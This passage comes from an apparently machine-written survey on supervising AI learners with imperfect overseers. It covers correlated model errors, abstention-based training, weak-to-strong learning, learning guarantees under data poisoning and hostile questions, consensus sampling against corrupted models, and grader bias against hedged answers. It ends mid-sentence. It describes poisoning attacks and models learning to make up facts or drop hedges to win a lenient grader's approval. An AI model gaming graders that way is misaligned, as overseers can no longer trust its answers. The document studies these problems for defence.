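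Pairwise correlation can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8%. On such problems, neither voting nor choosing the best model for each question can produce a right label. A vote can at most produce a "?", and only if the wrong answers differ.

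Choosing a checker from another company does less to prevent shared mistakes than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues compared classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9%. A more accurate checker usually helps more than a more different one, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when their makers and designs differ.

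When H tested whether a link led from A to C in the 2018 experiment, the result came from the network itself and not from X or any other model, so X's misconceptions couldn't affect it. Where the question allows it, running a program, looking up a record or measuring something gives the same kind of protection.

### Learning to ignore wrong labels

Any check will miss some wrong labels. The learner can still avoid learning from those that fit badly with everything else it has learned.

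Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, built an image classifier on this idea. It has an extra output for abstaining, with probability a, and no training label ever says "abstain". Let h be the ordinary loss on the given label, calculated from the remaining outputs after rescaling them to add up to 1. The loss on one image is

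(1 − a)h + c log(1/(1 − a)),

where c sets the penalty for abstaining. The first term shrinks as a grows, so abstaining lets the classifier escape a label that it finds implausible, and the second term charges for the escape. For a fixed h, the loss is lowest at a = 0 if h is at most c, and at a = 1 − c/h otherwise. With c = 1, a label to which the classifier gives a 50% chance has h = 0.69 and produces no abstention. A label with a 5% chance has h = 3.0, and a rises to 0.67.

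Thulasidasan and colleagues prove that if the penalty for abstaining, c, stays constant, long training ends with the classifier abstaining on everything or on nothing. If c is too low, abstaining adds little to the loss, so the classifier always abstains. Otherwise it slowly memorises the wrong labels until it no longer gives them low probability, and it stops abstaining. Their procedure starts with 20 rounds of ordinary training, then sets c so low that the classifier abstains on all but the easiest images, and raises it gradually. Someone still has to stop training at the right moment, using a validation set with clean labels.

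In one test, 10% of the training images had a smudge and a random label. The classifier learned to abstain on smudged images and almost nothing else. In another test, every training image of a monkey had a random label, and the classifier abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set.

They also used it to clean data. The abstaining classifier picked out suspect examples, and an ordinary one then trained on the rest. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

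| Random labels | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, cleaned data | Data removed | Noise left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 24% | 1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 90.7% | 41% | 3% |
| 60% | 79.7% | 86.3% | 56% | 7% |
| 80% | 67.2% | 74.8% | 75% | 16% |

With up to 40% label noise, this approach matched a hypothetical cleaner that could identify every wrong label. At 80% noise, it fell well short of the 86.4% accuracy that the perfect cleaner would have reached.

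The bad labels in all of these tests were random, so they contradicted one another. If an overseer instead labelled every monkey "cat", the classifier would learn the rule easily, h would be low, and nothing would cause the classifier to abstain. This kind of abstention therefore protects much better against random errors than against consistent ones, and correlated errors between models are mostly consistent.

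Later work has kept the design and changed the penalty. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applies the design to cancer pathology reports, with a separate "abstain" class for each of five tasks. *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues, 2026) trains models to mark out tissues and instruments in images of surgery. Its penalty is lowest when the abstention probability equals an estimate of the share of bad labels, so it doesn't push that probability towards zero. With 25% of the labels corrupted in images of cataract surgery, the best method raised the overlap between the marked and true regions from 61.0 to 66.4%. With clean labels, it gained half a point on the cataract images and lost more than one point on a harder set of abdominal images. The method needs the noise estimate in advance,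 and all the noise was artificial.

### Judges that pass on doubtful cases

An overseer can also withhold doubtful labels. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this to models that judge which of two responses people would prefer. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, it abstains and the pair goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If the strongest model abstains, the pair gets no label.

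The judges' stated confidence was far too high, so Jung and colleagues instead estimated confidence by prompting the same model five times, each time with a few example judgements from a different human annotator, and averaging the resulting probabilities. The estimate falls when the five simulated annotators disagree. This method halved GPT-4's calibration error.

To set a threshold, they took 500 pairs with known human preferences, began with a very strict cut-off and relaxed it step by step, for as long as a cautious upper estimate of the disagreement rate stayed below the target. This is enough to prove that the target holds with a chosen probability on similar data. On a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the results over 1,000 random splits were:

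| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, taking its confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted without the cautious margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges in sequence, cautious thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The cautious margin reduces coverage very little compared with fitting the threshold directly, and it meets the target reliably. The weaker models, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, judged more than half of the pairs that received a judgement. But 44% of pairs received none, and in a training loop those would be labelled "don't know" or sent to people.

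Alternatively, a cheap judge can escalate the cases it doubts, but like every method that relies on doubt, this misses the judge's confident mistakes. The 500 human judgements limit how often this happens overall, which agreement between models alone can't do. But they also define what counts as right, so if most people prefer a fluent mistake, a judge that agrees with them passes the test.

### Training on the labels a weak overseer is sure of

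If people come to supervise systems that know more than they do, many of the labels people provide will be wrong in ways they can't see. Researchers study this by using a small model in place of the human overseer. It labels the data, a stronger model trains on those labels, and the researchers compare the result with the same strong model trained on true answers.

The strong model usually does better than its teacher even with no filtering. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used GPT-2 to judge answers to science questions. GPT-2 was right 64.7% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its labels reached 77.9%. The learner already has a good deal of knowledge, and scattered errors partly cancel out, so it doesn't simply copy its labels as the arithmetic at the start of this section assumed it would. Still, training on true labels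 would have given 93.4%.

Lang and colleagues replace some of the weak model's labels with the strong model's own answers. They first train the strong model, on a different dataset with known answers, to predict the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If that probability is above 80%, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. Accuracy on the science questions rose to 83.3%. On yes-or-no reading questions it rose only from 65.9% to 68.6%, while training on true labels gave 89.9%.

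In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a small network uses the teacher's internal activations to estimate the chance that the teacher's answer is right. The strong model then trains only on the labels it scores highest. The table compares this with training on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels and on the same number of true labels. The first two rows are averages over five sets of multiple-choice questions, and the last is for chess puzzles.

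| Teacher (its accuracy) and student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B (43.1%), OLMo2 13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (52.6%), Qwen3 14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (6.9%), Qwen3 14B, chess | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

A teacher that is wrong more than half the time can thus be nearly as useful as an answer key, if there is a way to identify its correct answers. Agreement between two weak teachers was a less effective way to identify them. In the OLMo2 case, the student reached 76.7% when trained on labels that two teachers agreed on, which would be expected if the teachers share mistakes.

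Filtering discards most of the data. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose the cut-off to keep wrong labels below 10%, only 16.1% of the pool remained. The remaining examples are also easier than average, which explains part of the gain for the smaller chess students, but the larger ones did no better on randomly chosen puzzles of the same difficulty. According to the chess program Stockfish, some moves that the chess answer key marks as wrong are stronger than the key's own, which helps explain how weak labels could beat true ones.

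For preferences, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found that a strong model trained on the 30% of pairs about which a weak judge was most confident did better than one trained on human labels for all the pairs. They then replaced the cut-off with a weight, which is a gradual form of abstention. A pair on which the judge is split 50–50 gets zero weight, one at 75% gets a weight of 0.5, and one at 95% gets 0.9. The evidence is weaker than for the chess puzzles, because each experiment ran once and another model scored the results. If that model shares the weak judge's preferences, it would favour models trained on them.

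Uzunoğlu and colleagues also came closest to testing whether errors build up over generations. The 0.6-billion-parameter chess model taught a slightly larger one, which taught the next, up to 14 billion parameters. With random selection at each stage, the last student solved 39.1% of the puzzles, against 38.1% when the smallest model taught it directly. With trusted labels, it solved 48.2%, against 44.1%. So errors didn't build up in either case, and filtering raised the gain over direct teaching from 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points.

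The chess chain is easier than the 2018 loop in two ways. Each chess label comes from a single answer (k = 1), so mistakes don't multiply within a label. The filter also learned from puzzles with known solutions, though it became less reliable when the task changed form, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. The method drops doubtful labels instead of marking them "?". This is safe in the chess chain because every new teacher's answers go through a filter before anyone trains on them. In the 2018 loop, by contrast, H used X's sub-answers directly.

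## What can be guaranteed, and how many "I don't know" answers does it cost?

The estimates of how errors spread assumed that mistakes are independent, or that a check catches a fixed share of them. Learning theorists have looked for guarantees that hold whatever questions the learner gets. Some learners never give a wrong answer but may have to abstain a great many times. This guarantee usually requires a list of hypotheses that is certain to include the true one, and an overseer who supplies correct labels.

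### Learners that are never wrong

In the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework of Li and colleagues, the learner starts with a set H of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis gives an answer to every possible question. Questions can come in any order, including one chosen to make the learner fail. For each question, the learner either answers or outputs ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and it sees the true answer only after ⊥. The run fails if the learner gives even one wrong answer. The number of abstentions must also stay below a fixed limit, since otherwise a learner could succeed by always abstaining.

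If H is finite, the enumeration algorithm meets these conditions:

1. Work out which answer each remaining hypothesis gives to the question.
2. If they all agree, give that answer.
3. If they disagree, output ⊥, look at the true answer, and delete every hypothesis that gave a different one.

The learner never deletes the true hypothesis, so whenever the remaining hypotheses agree, their answer is right. It abstains only when they disagree, and each time it then deletes at least one, because they can't all match the true answer. The true hypothesis always remains, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

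In Li and colleagues' example, a bar has n regulars. One is an instigator, who starts a fight whenever present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With four regulars there are 4 × 3 = 12 hypotheses about who plays which role. Suppose Ann is the instigator and Cal the peacemaker:

| Guests | Remaining hypotheses | Learner's output | What the owner sees | Hypotheses left |
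|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben | 4 predict a fight, 8 don't | ⊥ | Fight | 4 |
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 2 predict a fight, 2 don't | ⊥ | No fight | 2 |
| Ben, Cal, Dot | None predicts a fight | "No fight" | Not needed | 2 |
| Ann, Dot | 1 predicts a fight, 1 doesn't | ⊥ | Fight | 1 |

The learner abstained three times, well below the limit of 11, and could answer one question before identifying the instigator. With 20 regulars, the limit is 379, while a learner that memorised each guest list separately might have to abstain more than a million times.

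In other problems the learner does reach the limit. Suppose exactly one of 100 bank accounts is fraudulent, and each question asks whether a particular account is the one. If the first 99 accounts are all innocent, the learner must abstain on all of them. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses a version of this example to argue for a less strict requirement.

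### What one mistake buys

In the bank example, a learner that is allowed one mistake never needs to abstain. It answers "innocent" every time until it is wrong, and that mistake identifies the fraudulent account.

Sayedi and colleagues prove a general bound for yes-or-no questions, assuming that the overseer reveals the truth after every question. A learner that may make k mistakes needs to abstain at most

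(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1))

times. For |H| = 100 and k = 1, that is 2 × √100 = 20, compared with 99 when no mistakes are allowed.

A learner that is allowed one mistake counts how many of the remaining hypotheses support each answer. If fewer than 10 support the less popular answer, the learner gives the more popular one. Otherwise it abstains. Each abstention eliminates at least 10 hypotheses, so the learner can abstain at most 10 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 10 hypotheses, and the enumeration algorithm can then finish with fewer than 10 more abstentions. Lowering the cut-off as the list shrinks reduces the total number of abstentions to about 14.

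Whether to allow mistakes in exchange for fewer abstentions depends on the error penalty L, since one mistake lowers the score as much as 1 + L abstentions. Allowing one mistake lowers the limit on abstentions by 79, which improves the worst-case score if L is below 78. Allowing a second lowers the limit by only 7, from 20 to 13, which improves the worst-case score only if L is below 6.

Counting hypotheses becomes impractical when H is large, but some problems have shortcuts. Suppose a person is allergic to some of 20 ingredients, but we don't know which, and reacts to any dish that contains at least one allergen. There are about a million hypotheses. Sayedi and colleagues' method for such problems tracks only whether each ingredient is known to be safe, known to be harmful, or still in doubt. If a dish has no known allergen and exactly one doubtful ingredient, the learner abstains, and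 the outcome shows whether that ingredient is harmful. If it has no known allergen and two or more doubtful ingredients, the learner predicts a reaction, and if that prediction is wrong, all of them are safe. Each abstention therefore resolves one ingredient and each mistake resolves at least two, so the number of abstentions plus twice the number of mistakes is at most 20.

### When some labels are wrong

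The enumeration algorithm has no protection against overseer error. Suppose the owner wrongly records "no fight" on the night when only Ann and Ben came. The learner deletes the four hypotheses that predicted a fight, including the true one. The other eight all predict no fight between Ann and Ben, so the learner will repeat the owner's mistake without abstaining whenever those two come alone. It won't be corrected, because it sees the correct answer only after abstaining.

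If at most b labels are wrong, the learner can protect itself by deleting a hypothesis only after b + 1 labels have contradicted it. The limit on abstentions then becomes

(b + 1)(|H| − 1) + b.

This is a derivation from the enumeration algorithm, not a result that Li and colleagues state:

1. Only wrong labels contradict the true hypothesis. There are at most b of them, so the learner never deletes it, and every answer on which the remaining hypotheses agree is right.
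2. The learner abstains only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so each label contradicts at least one of them.
3. If the label is right, it contradicts a false hypothesis. There are |H| − 1 false hypotheses, and each can take at most b + 1 contradictions before the learner deletes it. At most (b + 1)(|H| − 1) abstentions can therefore lead to right labels.
4. At most b abstentions can lead to wrong labels.

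For |H| = 100, the limit is 99 abstentions when b = 0 and 4 × 99 + 3 = 399 when b = 3. The bank example can reach 399 because the learner may need four "innocent" labels for each of the 99 innocent accounts, and the overseer may wrongly label the fraudulent account "innocent" three times.

This rule allows a fixed number of errors, b, but real overseers tend to make mistakes at some rate. If 1% of labels are wrong, 399 labels will contain about four errors, which is too many for b = 3. Raising b doesn't help, because each extra error allowed raises the limit by 100 labels, and those labels contain one more error on average. With 100 hypotheses, the worst-case guarantee therefore holds only if the error rate is below 1%.

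Independent errors are easier to handle, because the learner can ask the same question repeatedly and average the replies. Li and colleagues use this to estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads. To get within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence, their method abstains 185 times. But repetition doesn't help when an overseer misunderstands a question and gives the same wrong label each time.

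### Training data that an attacker has changed

The same idea works when the learner gets all its training data at once. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, consider an attacker who knows which question the learner will face and changes part of the training data so that the learner fails on it. Their learner gives each answer with the share of corrupted data that the answer can withstand.

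Suppose that, on 1,000 training examples, the best hypothesis that answers "yes" to a new question contradicts 4 labels, and the best that answers "no" contradicts 30. The learner answers "yes", which is guaranteed to be right if the attacker changed at most 29 examples, because the true hypothesis would then contradict at most 29 labels and every hypothesis that answers "no" contradicts at least 30.

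An attacker can still force the learner to abstain. If two hypotheses differ on 20 of the training examples, changing the labels of 10 makes both fit equally well, so nobody can tell from the data which is true. Balcan and colleagues use this argument to prove that no learner with the same guarantee can be sure of answering a larger set of questions than their learner can.

The share of questions the learner can still answer depends on the problem. In one example, a flat boundary separates two classes of points, which have nine coordinates each and are spread evenly through a ball. The learner can answer over 80% of questions when 1% of the data is corrupted. By the same formula, the guaranteed share falls to about 5% when 5% of the data is corrupted.

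### Hostile questions with true labels

An attacker may also leave the labels alone and choose misleading questions. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a stream of ordinary questions into which an attacker can insert any number of hostile ones. The hostile questions aren't marked. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the question was ordinary.

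For example, a learner might have to predict whether a load will break a shelf, knowing that the shelf holds 40 kg and breaks at 60 kg. An attacker can keep asking about loads in the gap between the heaviest known to be safe and the lightest known to break the shelf, and a learner that must answer could be wrong every time. A KWIK learner would avoid mistakes but might have to abstain without limit. Under Goel and colleagues' scoring, abstaining on the attacker's questions doesn't count against the learner. An ordinary load falls in the gap only if it is closer to the breaking point than every earlier load on the same side, which becomes rare as more loads arrive. Over a million questions, the learner makes no mistakes and abstains on ordinary loads about 28 times on average.

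For harder problems, the number of "I don't know" answers needed depends on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of questions for which H contains every possible combination of answers. For the shelf, d is 1, because a shelf that breaks at 40 kg can't hold 60 kg. If the learner knows how ordinary questions are distributed, Goel and colleagues' method makes at most d² log T mistakes and 6d wrongful abstentions on average over T questions. The learner abstains if a lot of uncertainty would remain whichever label is correct. Otherwise it gives the label that would leave more uncertainty, so that if it is wrong, the correct label removes much of the uncertainty.

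Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved both limits by using a single measure of uncertainty throughout. It starts no higher than (1 + T)^d, never falls below 1, and loses at least a quarter of its value with each mistake. The number of mistakes therefore can't exceed d log(1 + T)/log(4/3). With d = 10 and a million questions, the limits compare as follows:

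| Method | Mistakes | Wrongful abstentions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | 1,382 | 60 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | 480 | 2 |

Both methods still work if the learner doesn't see the right answer after abstaining, whereas a KWIK learner sees it only after abstaining. The newer method updates only after a mistake, so the overseer needs to give the right answer only when the learner has given a wrong one.

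Not knowing the distribution makes the problem much harder. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that the combined number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions must then grow at least in proportion to √T, even when d = 1. In their construction, 10,000 questions would come in 100 blocks of 100. Only one block is ordinary, and the learner can't tell which, so an abstention has a 1% chance of being wrongful. An answer has, on average, at least about a 0.4% chance of being wrong. Whatever the learner does, the expected total number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions is at least a few dozen.

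*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) showed that the total penalty can still grow more slowly than T for every H with finite d if the attacker fixes the hostile questions in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then reduced the penalty to the order of √(dT) and proved that this order is the best possible.

All these results assume the labels are true, so they don't protect against overseer error. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) extended the approach to randomly wrong labels, but only for simple thresholds like the shelf's breaking point. The main difficulty was deciding when to update, since the learner can no longer rely on any single label.

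### Abstaining when models agree too little

If several models are available and some may be corrupted, a system can restrict itself to responses that enough of them would have given. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do this with the probabilities that the models assign to a response. The designer chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt has two steps:

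1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a response.
2. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k.

If no attempt succeeds, the system abstains. With three models and s = 2, a response to which the models give probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.02 has a 79% chance of acceptance. A response with probabilities of 0.90, 0.001 and 0.001 has only a 0.3% chance, so a single corrupted model can't easily cause the system to accept a response that the other models rate as very improbable.

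With R attempts, the chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", including "wrong". If those models are wrong once in a million times on average, allowing ten attempts keeps the chance of a wrong answer to at most ten in a million. More attempts also mean fewer abstentions. With three models, two of them safe and sharing 20% of their probability, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten attempts and 12% for twenty.

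In a test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to 0% with four. With so few prompts, though, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%.

The main obstacle for language models is that two sound models may word a long answer so differently that their probability distributions barely overlap, so the system nearly always abstains. Short answers such as "yes" and "no" avoid this problem. The guarantee is also no better than the models, because a mistake they all tend to make will pass.

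### An overseer who doesn't know either

In KWIK, when the learner abstains, the overseer supplies the true answer. But the overseer may also be undecided. In *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2016) give the example of a person who labels web pages as about basketball or not. The person has no trouble until a page about basketball jerseys comes up, and then answers "I don't know". After seeing several such pages, the person may suddenly decide how to treat all of them, which the paper calls an epiphany.

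In this model, each new question from the undecided area has a probability β of causing the epiphany. Until then, the overseer answers ⊥ and the learner deletes no hypotheses. If β is 0.05, the wait averages 20 questions and has about a 99% chance of lasting no more than 88. If jersey pages are only 0.5% of all pages and the designer accepts a 1% error rate, the learner can finish without waiting for the epiphany by learning the other pages well enough.

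A KWIK learner has no such option, because it must never be wrong. An abstention rules out a hypothesis only if the overseer then provides a label, so the KWIK limit of |H| − 1 applies only to abstentions that the overseer resolves. If the overseer never decides about jerseys, an unlucky sequence of questions can make the learner abstain forever.

### Why language models don't get these guarantees

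Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an article on a website about AI alignment, considers using KWIK to predict how a person would answer questions. In its example, there are 100 experts, at least one of them good. If the experts with good records nearly agree, the system gives their prediction. Otherwise, it asks the person and adjusts the experts' records. According to the article, it is hard to show that KWIK learning is possible for anything much more complex than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

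The size of H is one reason. A model with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. Many of them behave identically, but the number of different hypotheses is still far too large for a limit of |H| − 1 to be useful. Checking whether hypotheses agree doesn't help either, because a set this flexible usually contains hypotheses that fit all the training data but disagree about a new question. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) notes that the learner of Balcan and colleagues must then abstain, and proposes a modified guarantee to avoid this.

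A designer can shorten the list by using a few trained models as the hypotheses. With five models and b = 3, the limit is only 4 × 4 + 3 = 19 abstentions. But the guarantee then holds only if one of the five answers every question correctly, and in the test of 67 models on mathematics problems, all 67 failed on the same 17 problems.

If the truth isn't in H, the learner can become certain of something false. Suppose that in the bar, fights break out only when Ann and Ben are both present, so there is no single instigator. The learner sees a fight with Ann and Ben, then no fight with Ann and Dot, with Ben and Dot, or with Ann and Cal. It abstains each time, after which only one hypothesis remains: Ben is the instigator and Dot the peacemaker. When Ben and Cal come in, it wrongly predicts a fight. Li and colleagues left the case where the truth is outside H as an open problem.

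Even with a suitable H, somebody has to supply the true answers. Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* describes a system that answers 100,000 questions a day while a person has time to answer one. If the system abstained on 1% of the questions, the person would need 1,000 days to answer one day's abstentions. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* explains that the person's one answer is most informative on a question where the candidate predictors disagree. But finding such a question requires separate predictors to compare, and a single neural network doesn't provide a list of the hypotheses it might have learned.

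## What happens when the overseer's knowledge or grading does not match the learner's?

The guarantees in the last section require correct labels, but a learner can start making things up even when every label is true, if the labels contain facts the learner has no way of knowing.

### Four combinations of knowledge

Suppose the town clerk writes the season when the archive gives a person's birthday, and "?" when it doesn't. The learner may or may not know the birthday from somewhere else, so there are four cases:

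| | Learner knows the answer | Learner doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk knows it and writes "autumn" | Learns to give answers it knows | Learns to assert what it doesn't know |
| Clerk doesn't know it and writes "?" | Learns to withhold answers it knows | Learns to abstain when it doesn't know |

The clerk is honest, but the labels do harm whenever the clerk knows the answer and the learner doesn't, or the reverse. One such label does little harm because the learner can memorise it. After hundreds of them, the learner may pick up a general rule, such as naming a season whenever a question concerns a stranger.

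John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 lecture at UC Berkeley that what a training answer teaches a model depends on what the model already knows (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). In an example reported by The Decoder, the training data ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the answer "Solo". This teaches a model that has read about the film to answer from what it knows, but teaches a model that hasn't to answer anyway. The people who write the labels usually can't tell which they are teaching, because they don't know what the model knows.

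Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) had already described both kinds of mismatch. A model that imitates a person asks for missing information as often as that person does. If the person knows more than the model, the model asks too rarely and instead guesses, acting as confidently as someone who had seen the fact. A model that knows more than the person asks for information it doesn't need. Gao considered the overconfident model more dangerous because its output doesn't show that it guessed.

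The same thing can happen when the overseer is another model. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, pointed out that a model trained to copy ChatGPT's replies may learn to invent facts when ChatGPT knows the answer and it doesn't, and to abstain on questions that it can answer but ChatGPT can't. Goldberg concluded that truthfulness requires reinforcement learning, where made-up answers eventually score badly. In the comments, one reader objected that training that changes the whole network might just teach it the new facts. Another countered with OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where models trained on demonstrations made things up less often than models that also had reinforcement learning.

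### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the case where the overseer knows more than the learner. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S a large set of factual questions, 170 times each, and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts.

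The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised all of them, and its accuracy had fallen. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results of all their runs in a formula:

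accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned),

where both shares are fractions of the training data. If half the data is unknown, memorising that half should cost about 4 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Training only on unknown facts lowered accuracy far more. On test questions where the model's top answer had always been right before training, it got only 55.8% right afterward, compared with 97.5% when it trained on facts it had sometimes got right.

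This shows that unfamiliar labels can do harm, but not quite the harm Schulman predicted. The model gave wrong answers about facts it had known, whereas Schulman's argument is about questions it never could answer. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes such errors mainly to interference, in which new facts overwrite stored ones and the model forgets more when the two overlap more. That would fit Gekhman and colleagues' finding that the penalty in the formula was only 3.0, compared with 8.3, for kinds of question absent from the training data. In the 2026 paper, keeping the model's outputs close to what they had been before training reduced the harm, which suggests that a model can learn new facts without losing so many old ones.

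Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested Schulman's argument more directly. They reasoned that a model can't work out the right answers to unfamiliar training questions, so it learns whichever single guess fits their labels best. They trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with four options, where the answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% B and 50% C, whatever the right answer was. The model still favoured the right option on familiar questions.

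They then replaced the labels of unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they instead gave that label to the same number of randomly chosen questions, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So the learner needs "I don't know" labels on the questions it can't answer itself, which is why R-Tuning assigns them to the questions the learner gets wrong.

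Gekhman and colleagues tried this replacement on the dataset with half unknown facts. The shares here are calculated from their figures for coverage and accuracy when answering:

| Label on unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Stopped at the peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped at the peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
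| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels lowered overall accuracy by 7 points at the peak and reduced the share of wrong answers by 35 points. Accuracy when answering stayed at 61.8% regardless of training length.

Recent work supports matching the labels to the learner, although it tests small models. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote training responses for Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. The version that kept only claims the model could consistently recall before fine-tuning reduced false statements the most, improved the models' refusals on questions they couldn't answer, and largely preserved their general abilities. However, restricting the data to the facts a model knows best may lower accuracy. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training only on facts that the model always got right led to 40.5% accuracy, compared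 with 43.6% for facts it sometimes got right.

### Do graders mark down doubt?

Goldberg's argument for reinforcement learning depends on a grader that recognises made-up answers. Schulman acknowledged that human raters often can't check a claim, so they reward whatever sounds right. A grader may also penalise a correct answer because it sounds unsure.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer) to score plain, emphatic and hesitant replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hesitant ones −1.86. In the comparisons used to train that model, people had chosen hesitant texts 9% less often than plain ones. Those texts also differed in other ways, so hesitation may not have been the only reason.

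People seem fairer when they only have to decide whether an answer is correct. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. Human graders with a reference answer were accurate on 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones. Model judges, which had the same references, often did much worse. This is how often they accepted GPT-4's correct answers:

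| Judge | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

One of the stronger hedges began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably mistake for an abstention. But such mistakes can't explain the result of a separate test, in which Llama 3 70B had to choose the better of two responses. It preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when GPT-4o's contained hedges.

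Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model on a standard ranking. A good reward model should prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one, but all five preferred the plain wrong answer. The models' accuracy at picking a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct one began with "I'm not entirely sure". Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining by removing the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to hedging.

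These studies show that a learner trained on such grades can raise its score by dropping its hedges, without changing its answers. They don't show how graders would score "I don't know", because they tested hedged answers, not abstentions.

### How a lenient grader lowers the threshold

A grader that accepts wrong answers also changes when it pays to answer at all. With an error penalty of L = 1, answering should pay only when the chance p of being right is above 50%. Suppose the grader accepts every right answer but also accepts 30% of wrong ones. An answer then has three possible results:

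- It is right, with probability p, and scores 1.
- It is wrong but the grader accepts it, with probability 0.3(1 − p), and scores 1.
- It is wrong and the grader rejects it, with probability 0.7(1 − p), and scores −1.

The average score is

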